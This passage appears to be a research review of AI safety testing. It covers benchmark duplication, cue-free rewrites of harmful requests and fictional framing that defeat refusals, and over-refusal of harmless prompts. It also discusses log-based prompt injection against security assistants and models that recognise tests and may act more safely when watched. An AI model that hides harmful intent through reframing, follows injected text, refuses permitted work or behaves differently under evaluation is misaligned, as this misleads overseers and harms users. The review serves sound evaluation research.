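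Nobody expects mathematics problems to be as varied as real attacks, so comparing AdvBench with them is generous to AdvBench. But mathematics problems describe many different people and objects, whereas harmful requests share a subject and often a sentence structure, which raises their similarity scores. HarmBench is a better comparison because it contains the same kind of request as AdvBench. At the 0.85 threshold, 16% of HarmBench's requests had a near-duplicate, compared with about 89% of AdvBench's, so the nature of harmful requests can't explain most of the repetition in AdvBench.

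Repeated requests make a test look more precise than it is. When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-duplicates, at a threshold of 0.9, AdvBench shrank from 520 requests to 207. If a model fails on 4% of requests, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points with 520 independent requests and about 2.7 with 207. Repeats also give extra weight to whichever harms the dataset's writers repeated, which changes the shares q(t) in the formula for the reported failure rate.

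### Why the rewritten requests succeeded

When a model rewrote the requests to remove the cues, attacks succeeded far more often. Averaged over ten target models, the success rate for AdvBench was 3.86% with the original requests and 87.54% with the rewritten ones. For HarmBench, the two rates were 10.55% and 79.10%. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models had mostly been refusing because of the cues, not the malicious intent.

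However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the cues, because rewriting a request could also move it into an unreal setting. Fictional framing already works as an attack, and the attackers trained by Bullwinkel and colleagues and by Tava both drifted toward it. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed one version of each request that changed only the wording and another that changed only the setting. The results show that these models' safeguards often fail when a request is rewritten, but not how much of the failure comes from missing cues.

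A change of setting may also change what the user is asking for. A novelist and a smuggler might both want a believable account of smuggling, but the novelist's version doesn't have to work. Golchin and Wetter tried to deal with this by having OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rate every answer for both safety and practicality. They gave the judge a description of the original harmful aim and counted an attack as successful only if the answer served that aim and would work in the real world with reasonable adjustments.

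This is a sensible check, but the judge considered at least 98% of the unsafe answers practical, so the second rating removed very few of them. Knowing the original aim may also have led the judge to read a specific harm into general advice. In one published example, Golchin and Wetter explain how nine parts of an answer correspond to the tactics of real influence operations. A reader who could make those connections would already know a lot about the tactics. The experiment did not measure how much such an answer would help an attacker.

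GPT-5.1 did the rewriting as well as the judging, which makes an independent check of its ratings more important. Three human experts rated 100 responses, and GPT-5.1 agreed with their majority on 90% for safety and 94% for practicality. The experts agreed with one another less often, 82% and 77% of the time. But the 90% figure is weak evidence that GPT-5.1 can recognize a safe answer, because most responses in the experiment were unsafe. If 88% of the sampled responses were unsafe, a judge that labeled everything unsafe would have agreed with the experts about 88% of the time.

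Even so, errors of this size could not explain the result. If the judge had wrongly called the answer unsafe in every disagreement about safety, the success rate on AdvBench would fall by about ten points, to roughly 78%. Golchin and Wetter scored the answers to the original requests by a looser rule that ignored practicality, which could only have raised the initial rates. The increase is real by their definition of success, and the main doubts are about what caused it and how useful the answers are.

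Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in showing that existing datasets are inadequate, so a replication would be useful. Their published prompts should make one easier. They also suggest that companies' internal tests probably depend on similar cues, because the models also appeared reasonably safe in those tests. The inference is weak because a private test could miss the same failures for other reasons. Some companies' tests, such as OpenAI's jailbreak sets, also go well beyond blunt requests.

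### The effect of a single word

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, changed one word at a time, which makes the cause much easier to identify. They took 130 harmful prompts that all eight of their open-weight models (up to 27 billion parameters) had answered, and added an unrelated alarming word to the end of each. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In a more detailed test of one model, they kept only the cases in which the model could name the out-of-place word when asked separately, and refusals still rose by 19 to 33 points.

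Zhang and colleagues also took harmless prompts that the models had refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by 2 points at most. These effects are much smaller than the increases of 84 and 69 points that followed the rewriting of AdvBench and HarmBench. The comparison is rough, because a blunt request may contain several cues and the models were different, but it gives some reason to think that the change of setting contributed to those increases.

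*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) offers some evidence that wording alone does not explain refusals. It reports that AdvBench requests drew refusals 100% of the time with or without trigger words, while harmless prompts drew them 59% of the time if they sounded alarming and 8% if they did not. Because both groups of harmful requests were already at 100%, the comparison could not have revealed a modest effect of the words. A request can also state a harmful purpose plainly in mild language. The two sets of results are compatible if alarming words mainly affect borderline cases, such as the prompts that Zhang and colleagues chose because models sometimes answered them.

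Dataset writers may also misjudge which words matter. Zhang and colleagues scored 71,583 words by how far each one pushed a model's internal state toward refusal. None of the top ten words in a ranking based on harmless prompts appeared on the researchers' own list of 99 harmful words, which they based on the categories of two safety benchmarks. Sexual terms and slurs ranked above many words about weapons. The rankings also varied between models, with rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 between the main model and the other seven. Zhang and colleagues recommend controlling vocabulary in safety tests, and these differences suggest that one fixed word list would not be enough.

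### Harmless requests that models refuse

A model that reacts too strongly to alarming words will refuse some harmless requests, an error known as over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. If all the harmful prompts in a dataset sound alarming and all the harmless ones sound mild, testing on it can't distinguish a model that recognizes harm from one that only reacts to alarming words, and training on it would reward both.

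*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the early work on this problem. XSTest, the first benchmark devoted to it, used 250 handwritten safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones. OR-Bench expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts and found, across 32 models, that safer models tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

Newer models do very well on XSTest but not on later collections. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave harmless prompts from several benchmarks to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The table separates refusals that the models wrote from requests that a provider's filter blocked. Claude Opus 5 was the only model with a substantial number of blocked requests.

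| Benchmark | Prompts | Refusals, range for six models | Refusals by Opus 5 | Blocked before or during Opus 5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% to 2.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 1,319 | 6.2% to 32.8% | 6.2% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% to 45.2% | 15.7% | 13.0% |

A developer who used only XSTest might conclude that over-refusal had almost disappeared. The newer collections concentrate on prompts that models are likely to refuse, so their rates don't estimate how often an ordinary user is refused. Some of their prompts may also be less clearly harmless than their labels suggest. But the differences between models are large, and ignoring the filter would make Opus 5 look much more permissive than it is in use. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, its users would have received no answer to about 24% of the prompts, compared with 6% if the filter is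 ignored.

Over-refusal can also affect a whole subject. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused nearly every case in a test of rare-disease diagnosis, while two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused none. The refusals were blocks with no text, so it is unclear whether particular words or the subject itself triggered them. Such a filter would have passed a test made up only of harmful biology requests.

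To avoid rewarding a model for refusing everything, a developer can subtract one refusal rate from another:

J = (share of risky requests refused) − (share of harmless requests refused)

This measure, called Youden's J, is 1 for a model that separates the two groups perfectly and 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing. Weidener and colleagues used it with 141 protein-design prompts, written in groups of three. The prompts in each group described the same task but had targets of different biological risk. Refusal rates for 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, although six models refused more often.

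Weidener and colleagues checked that every technical keyword appeared at more than one level of risk. This makes it less likely that models are simply reacting to particular words, but doesn't exclude it, since the high-risk prompt they publish as an example still contains "toxin" and "select agent" (a US legal category for dangerous pathogens and toxins). The high-risk prompts are meant to represent legitimate research, so it is debatable whether models should refuse them. J measures whether a model treats the groups differently, but someone still has to decide which requests belong in each group.

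### The case for blunt prompts

Blunt prompts are still useful as a minimum test, because some models help even with openly criminal requests. On the original HarmBench requests, Golchin and Wetter measured attack success rates of 36% for xAI's Grok 4, 21.5% for a small Qwen model and 0.5% for GPT-4o. A rate of 36% is an urgent problem for a developer, even though blunt prompts don't cover every threat.

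These prompts also work well as a regression check, a fixed test repeated after every update to see whether something that used to work has broken. They are cheap to run, and reviewers seldom disagree about whether the model should refuse. If an update caused a model to start failing on 2% of such requests, a set of 207 independent prompts would have about a 98% chance of revealing at least one failure (1 − 0.98²⁰⁷). Adding near-duplicates would raise that chance only slightly.

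A low failure rate on blunt prompts is much weaker evidence about other attacks. GPT-4o tied for the lowest attack success rate on the original HarmBench requests but had the highest, 89%, on the rewritten ones. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two sets of results is about −0.1. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the original results poorly predicted which models would best resist the rewritten requests. Developers can reasonably use blunt prompts to reject a model or detect a broken safeguard. They need other tests to estimate resistance to attackers who hide their purpose, and harmless prompts with alarming words to detect over-refusal.

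### Simulated attacks in network security

Researchers in network security faced similar problems more than twenty years ago. An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic for signs of attack. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested such systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency, on simulated traffic from an imaginary Air Force base. The laboratory used simulation mainly to protect privacy and because real intrusion data was sensitive.

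McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) pointed out that the laboratory had published no evidence that detectors would behave the same way on simulated and real traffic. It also criticized the mix of attacks. The laboratory had included 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain administrator privileges but only 64 probes, in which an attacker looks for weaknesses, although probes were by far the most common attacks reported at the time.

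Some simulated attacks also carried an accidental label. The detector in *PHAD* (Mahoney and Chan, 2001) found 72 of the 201 attacks in the 1999 data. *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) traced many of the detections to a counter that limits how many network devices a packet of data can pass through. This counter was one lower in hostile packets than in normal traffic, probably because the laboratory had generated the two on different machines.

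To show how much such accidents could matter, Mahoney and Chan built a detector that should have been useless. It checked one byte of each incoming connection request and raised an alarm at any value absent from its training data. The best version, which checked part of the sender's address, detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the official evaluation had detected between 40% and 55%. When Mahoney and Chan mixed in real traffic from a university server, their detector found no attacks. The simulated normal traffic came from only 29 outside addresses, compared with 24,924 in the real traffic, so an unfamiliar address was suspicious only in the simulation.

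KDD'99, a popular dataset derived from the 1998 simulation, did not include the packet counter among its 41 features, but duplicates were a serious problem. In *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (2009), Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues found that 78% of its training records and 75% of its test records were repeats. Among attack records, 93% and 88% were repeats. They trained seven standard machine-learning methods on three samples each, producing 21 classifiers. All 21 correctly labelled the same 98% of the training records and 87% of the test records.

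These easy records made weak detectors look strong and made good ones hard to tell apart. Repetition also encouraged detectors to learn the most common attacks at the expense of rarer and often more harmful ones. It could also make a detector look worse than it was. One method scored only 65% on the original test, largely because it mislabelled a single record that appeared very often, and it did better on a version without duplicates.

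The data stayed in use after its flaws were published. *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) described the 1999 data as widely used even though researchers knew about its artefacts.

The packet counter is an imperfect parallel to triggering cues, because it had nothing to do with what made an attack harmful, whereas a request to steal something is evidence of bad intent. Removing every alarming word from a safety dataset would therefore create a different distortion. A developer can instead include alarming words in both harmful and harmless prompts, so that the words alone don't reveal which prompts are harmful.

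## Simulated attackers and users compared with real people

Most of the test prompts discussed so far are single messages. For longer conversations, developers often have a language model play the person, giving it a role description and a goal. The model writes one message at a time, reading each reply before it continues. A stopping rule ends the conversation when the simulated person reaches the goal, gives up or runs out of turns.

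Each part can contain a threat assumption. In *VirtualCrime* (2026), the simulated criminal takes one action per turn and is instructed to reach the objective in as few turns as possible, unlike a romance fraudster who spends months winning a victim's trust. The instructions also call for realistic criminal behaviour, but other models rate the realism without comparing the behaviour with that of real offenders. Stopping rules also contain assumptions. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that in τ-bench, a popular test of customer-service agents, the simulated customer cannot decline the goal. A simulated attacker built the same way would never lose interest or look for an easier target.

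The role-player's own habits determine whatever the description leaves out, and they sometimes override the description. *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection* (2026) contains simulated scams that begin with a text message. Some victims described as highly sceptical still complied when the scammer claimed to hold a hostage. In most other kinds of scam, the victims behaved as described.

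Habits also differ between models. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compared group chats about bullying written by three models with chats in which teenagers had played the same kinds of roles. All three models reproduced the broad structure, such as the bullies' power over the victim. But GPT-4o toned down the harmful content, Grok-2 exaggerated the aggression, and Llama 3.3 came closest overall but blurred the differences between roles. Experts labelled the teenagers' chats while GPT-4o labelled the synthetic ones, which may explain some of the measured differences. The teenagers were also acting, so the comparison doesn't show how actual bullies write.

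### Simulated customers and 451 real people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison so far. In it, 451 people played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, working in three groups that each covered all the tasks. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The customer-service agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

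They compared behaviour on four dimensions: communication style, how much information the customer gives at a time, how the customer handles uncertainty, and how the customer reacts when things go wrong. Each dimension averages several features. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

score = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

which is 100 when the two values are equal. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives about 7.

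The overall index averages the four dimensions and two other scores. One compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty, and the other compares the ratings both kinds of customer gave the agent afterwards. The table shows the scores of the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, beside those Zhou and colleagues got by comparing the groups of people with one another.

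| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Overall index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Communication style accounts for about two-fifths of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7. Some of these style differences may matter little in a safety test, since a target may respond similarly to a polite request and a curt one. Other differences clearly affected the outcome. Simulated customers tended to give a name, email address and order number at once, where a real customer might just ask for help with a return. Simulated customers were also more cooperative than real ones and made fewer accusations when the agent failed.

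The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with real people. With most general-purpose simulators, its success rate was higher, reaching up to 77.8%. Its rates were lower with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the complex tasks, not to greater realism.

More capable models were not reliably better at simulating people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 on the index, below the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at 69.5. The index rose reliably with general ability only in OpenAI's GPT series. Zhou and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini about the differences they had found. On 50 tasks, some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

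The participants were ordinary adults playing customers, not attackers, so neither the index nor the inflated success rate measures how closely a simulated swindler resembles a real one. The role-playing models' habits may still carry over, because developers use similar models to play attackers. A simulated attacker that reveals its whole purpose at the start, or politely gives up after a refusal, would be easier to resist than a more careful person, so the target would look safer than it is. But training may remove these habits from an attacker model, and a program that never gets bored may be harder to resist than a person. Customer-service data can't show which effect is larger.

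An attacker's response to refusal is especially important. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared users' actual next messages in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with simulated ones. Real users changed how often they pushed back when the assistant challenged something they had said. The main GPT simulator changed far less and tended to restate its request instead. A second GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users. This variation suggests that developers should check whether the particular model they use reacts to the assistant as people do, as well as whether it pushes back as often overall.

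Simulated ordinary users can also produce misleading results. Measuring how often a misuse detector raises false alarms requires harmless conversations. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reports that one such detector looked better on 183 synthetic conversations about topics such as cooking and travel than on 2,000 real conversations from WildChat. The synthetic conversations were easy to distinguish from the attacks because they were cleaner and did not match them in length. WildChat also contains some jailbreaks, so a few of the apparent false alarms may have been correct.

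### Simulated reactions to security and privacy risks

Developers may also want simulated people who face a threat, such as the recipients of a fraudulent message. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models against the results of 15 earlier studies of real people. The 30 tests cover attitudes, behaviour, and relationships between the two, such as whether people who worry more about privacy disclose less. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100.

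The behaviour scores need some care. Each test compares how common a behaviour is under two conditions. Let r be the ratio of the two rates, arranged so that a value above 1 matches the direction found in people. Then:

score = 50r, if r is at most 1

score = 50 + 50 (ln r / ln 100), if r is between 1 and 100

A simulation scores 50 if the condition made no difference. If the condition made the behaviour 40% more common, the simulation scores only about 54, even if the human effect was exactly the same. A score of 95 requires a ratio of about 63. The formula does not include the size of the human effect, so a very high score may mean that the simulation exaggerated it. A score below 50 means that the simulation got the direction of the effect wrong.

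Some simulations reversed the human effect. In one original study, people disclosed more sensitive information after being given explicit control over which answers the researchers would publish, but simulated people disclosed less with some combinations of model and persona. Another study found that people disclosed more on a casual website than on a professional-looking one. Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced this direction when given only demographic details. Its score of 76 implies that disclosure was about 11 times as common on the casual site. With personas written for the scenario, it scored 1, which implies that disclosure was about a fiftieth as common there.

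The second set of personas distrusted the casual site but trusted the professional one. Li and colleagues found that simulated people often applied security rules too broadly or behaved in an idealized way, and they advise caution about using them in adversarial tests. The scam victims who complied against their instructions were not careful enough, so developers can't correct for the problem by assuming that simulated people are always too careful. Bigger models did not solve the problem, as GPT-4.1 had the lowest average score, about ten points below the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini.

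### A scripted stand-in for the target

Researchers sometimes simulate the target too, for example to avoid paying for thousands of calls to a real model. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested how well this works for assistants that read security logs, where an intruder can leave text meant to influence the assistant's conclusions. They wrote a program that simulated the assistant's responses based on published findings about such attacks, and compared it with GPT-4o-mini. The comparison covered four types of attack, four levels of defence and three tasks, with 120 malicious log entries for each combination.

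For the bluntest type of attack, the program predicted that 92% of attempts would make an undefended assistant label a malicious entry as harmless. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, none did, whatever the level of defence. The same type sometimes worked on the other two tasks, writing summaries and recommending a response, but never more than 15% of the time. Pandey and Bhujang explain that the program's predictions were based on earlier research, in which blunt attacks had been effective.

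The program's average error was 30 percentage points for labelling, 27 for summaries and 22 for recommendations. Predicting that no attack would ever work would have been more accurate on every task, with errors of about 13, 26 and 13 points, calculated by averaging the published success rates. A developer who trusted the program would have spent effort on an attack that the real model already resisted. The experiment used only one real model. A more recent calibration might have done better, but it would also go out of date as models change.

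### Automated and manual attacks on the same challenges

People and automated tools sometimes attack the same systems outside simulations. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website with security challenges. In most of the 30 challenges, the user had to make a model reveal a secret. Users could type messages by hand or write a program to send them.

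The researchers counted success once for each user-challenge pair, however many attempts it took. Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Fewer than 2% of individual messages succeeded.

Mulla and colleagues say in one place that 5.2% of users used automation and in another that 5.2% of attacks did. The figure fits pairings of a user with a challenge better than it fits either users or attacks. Users tried an average of 3.96 challenges each, which makes about 6,630 pairings, and 347 of these (5.2%) involved automation. More than half of the 347 also included manual work. These mixed efforts succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones.

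The users chose whether to automate, so the gap of about 22 points isn't simply the effect of automation. People who write a program for a puzzle are probably more skilled and more determined than people who type a few messages and leave. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. The choice of challenge can also bias the gap in either direction. For example, someone who can solve a puzzle by hand in five minutes has little reason to automate it, so automation tends to appear on harder puzzles, which would make it look less effective than it is.

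The method for identifying automation adds some uncertainty. Mulla and colleagues initially labelled sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, then used a classifier and two language models to sort less obvious cases. A script that sent only a few requests could be labelled manual, and they acknowledge that some methodical people were probably labelled automated.

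Even a fair comparison of success rates would not show that automated attacks resemble human ones. A program that accurately imitated Crucible's manual users would succeed on about 47.6% of their challenges, so a much higher rate would suggest that it attacks differently. An equal rate would not prove resemblance either, because two attackers can succeed equally often with different strategies on different targets. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with human testers, covered in the next section, also measures success. Crucible's users were also solving puzzles on a site built for that purpose, with no victim and no risk of arrest.

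### Comparisons with actual offenders

Direct comparisons between simulated attackers and real offenders are very rare. In *ScamAgents* (2025), people rated 50 simulated scam calls and 50 transcripts of real ones, and the simulated calls scored slightly lower for plausibility (3.4 versus 3.6) and persuasiveness (3.6 versus 3.9). These ratings show that the simulated calls sounded believable, but not whether the simulated scammers chose the same victims, made the same demands or gave up at the same point as real ones.

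Other papers contain data that could be used for a comparison, but don't make one. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) puts 18 conversations written by ChatGPT in the same benchmark as real scam conversations, but states that it doesn't treat the 18 as naturally occurring. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) records the actions and survey answers of human red-teamers in a simulated company network. A developer could check a simulated intruder against these records, although the red-teamers had permission to attack. Outside researchers can't make a similar check for attacks on chatbots, because no large public record of real attacks is known to exist.

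### When the target recognizes a test

An unrealistic attacker can also reveal to the target model that the scenario is a test, and the model may then behave differently than it would with a real user.

Needham and colleagues published the first systematic measurement in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had nine leading models classify each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as a test or real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript receives a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best model reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools.

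*EvalDetectBench* repeated the exercise with newer models and tests. Across 12 models, AUROC for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. Models also recognized tests consisting of harmful requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified at least 90% of transcripts from StrongREJECT, a set of such requests, as tests, whichever question the researchers asked.

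The exact values depend on the method. Changing the questions could shift AUROC by up to 0.08. Results also depended on which model had written the assistant's side of a real conversation, because every judging model rated Claude's conversations as more like real use. The researchers also asked directly whether each transcript was a test, but a model in the middle of a task may never consider that possibility.

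A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which the model said unprompted that it might be in a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who searched only the models' written reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

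Reading a model's internal state might reveal that it recognizes a test even when it doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six models, with AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two groups, but not that they recognize any particular prompt as a test. To study such recognition, Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of method they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activity.

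The symbol appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on 14.8% of real WildChat conversations, 5.0% of HarmBench requests and 2.6% of StrongREJECT requests. This model seems to have reacted mainly to exam-like questions, and it may have missed or failed to mark other tests. Still, the contrast with Gemini's 90% suggests that a model may recognize a harmful request as a test when someone asks whether it is one, without necessarily considering this while answering the request.

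### How recognition changes behaviour

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In the studies that Donnelly and colleagues review, models that mention being tested often behave more safely, and adding or removing such mentions from a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. Another experiment altered models' internal representation of being tested and found effects that varied in size and direction. Another found that adding or removing the mentions had little effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. A correlation between mentioning a test and behaving safely is hard to interpret on its own, because scenarios that look more artificial may be easier to handle safely for other reasons.

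If recognizing a test does make a model more careful, the test can greatly underestimate how often the model fails in deployment. As an invented example, suppose a model fails on 1% of the attacks it takes to be tests and 5% of the others. If it takes 99% of the attacks in a test and 5% of those in deployment to be tests, its failure rate will be about 1.0% in the test and 4.8% in deployment. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, the results can reveal only a limited amount about how it behaves otherwise, however many tests a developer combines.

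An obviously artificial scenario could also overstate the attack success rate. *EvalDetectBench* notes that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it realizes that its actions have no consequences.

### Scenarios built from real conversations

Realistic scenarios give a model fewer reasons to suspect it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI builds such scenarios from users' conversations. The company removes identifying details, cuts off each conversation after a user message, and has a new model write the next reply.

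The researchers then had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It labelled only 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as tests, so the replayed conversations were about as convincing as real ones. The traditional tests covered mathematics, coding, cheating and scheming but included no set of ordinary harmful requests, so the contrast with typical synthetic safety data could be smaller.

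GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how someone might be checking its work far more often in tests than in real conversations. It did so in 62% of transcripts from the scheming tests and 76% from the cheating tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because a new model may request a file or run a command that never appeared in the original conversation. OpenAI had another model invent the results. When this simulator had little information, a model asked to pick out the real transcript chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past results and read-only versions of online services.

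Williams and colleagues also checked whether replayed conversations predict how models behave after release. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving users about tools. OpenAI also had sets of difficult prompts for some of these, and among that group, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts correctly predicted 7.

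Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst error was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test software and the real service, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

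Outside researchers can use public conversations instead. Predictions based on WildChat conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's recent data.

Replayed conversations use real users instead of simulated ones, but those users were responding to an older model. The simulation ends after one reply, so an attacker can't change tactics against the new model. OpenAI also left out temporary chats and users who don't allow it to train on their data, and careful attackers may prefer to use temporary chats and opt out of training.

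Like records of misuse, replayed conversations are likely to miss rare catastrophes, and OpenAI itself recommends traditional tests for severe harms that rarely occur.

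## Safety training on simulated attacks and the attacks it leaves out

Developers use simulated attacks as training data in several ways. In supervised training, they pair each attack with a sample answer, usually a refusal, which the target model learns to imitate. In preference training, they show the model two answers to the same attack and mark one as better. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for resisting the attack. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate filter to block harmful prompts or answers.

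Preference data and examples meant for imitation aren't interchangeable. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a model trained partly on the better answers from public preference data. It failed on 66.0% of HarmBench's direct harmful requests, compared with 59.1% for a model trained without safety examples. The researchers suspect that the better answer in a pair can still be a poor one to imitate.

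Rewards contain assumptions too. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, first train their defender with this rule:

reward = 0, if the model complies

reward = 0.55 + 0.45Q, if it refuses

Here Q is the quality rating of the refusal, from 0 to 1. Even the worst refusal gets a reward of 0.55. All the prompts at this stage are harmful, so the reward gives the model no incentive to recognize a harmless one.

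### Filters trained on written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) generated training data for filters from a list of rules they call a constitution. The rules name categories of harmful and harmless content. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category, and another model removed accidental refusals. The researchers then multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks. They also added collections of ordinary harmless text.

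Written rules make some threat assumptions unusually easy to see. The published example, which covers chemical weapons, lists school chemistry and cooking as harmless, but also phishing and counterfeiting, because this filter isn't supposed to stop those crimes. A filter trained on such data learns to let phishing and counterfeiting through, so other safeguards have to stop them.

Including examples generated from the harmless rules improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the comparison filter still had the ordinary harmless text. Developers usually set a filter's threshold by how many harmless prompts it may block, so a filter that can't distinguish harmless prompts from attacks lets more attacks through.

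Gaps in the harmless rules may also have led the filters to block harmless questions. They wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU but 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder science exam. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the filters' limited ability to interpret technical material, and larger filters did make fewer such errors. But many of the harmless chemistry rules concern household products and school lessons, so a shortage of advanced harmless examples could have contributed.

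Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, kept this way of producing data and used rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They suggest that data closer to real traffic could produce better filters. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open filter, also starts from written rules. Of its 1.26 million examples, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless prompts close to the boundary of a rule, and 17% are ordinary harmless prompts. Harmful prompts outnumber ordinary harmless ones two to one, but they are presumably a small minority of what people send to chatbots.

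### How an assumption becomes behaviour

A skewed test misreports a model's failure rate but leaves the model as it was. Training on the same data changes the model. Supervised training, for example, tries to minimize

training loss = Σ q(t) ℓ(t)

where q(t) is again the share of threat type t in the data and ℓ(t) is the average penalty for answering that type badly. If q(t) is zero, the type adds nothing to the loss. The model's behaviour on it then depends entirely on what carries over from other types.

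The invented chatbot from the first section failed on 2% of direct requests, 10% of role-play requests and 50% of split requests. If training on data without split requests changed these rates to 0%, 1% and 50%, the failure rate on a test with the same mix of requests as before would fall from 3.6% to 0.2%. In deployment, it would fall only from 23.6% to 20.3%.

Safety training can also teach a model to refuse harmless prompts that share a feature with attacks. In *CHASE*, the attacker settled on fictional and role-play framings, and the defender was trained on its successful attacks. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset not written to resemble attacks. After training, the defender refused none of 100 new Alpaca prompts. On XSTest, however, it answered only 8% of the safe prompts set in games or fiction and 16% of questions about fictional characters'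 privacy, compared with 96% of those about public figures. Some of this may reflect how the model behaved before the training.

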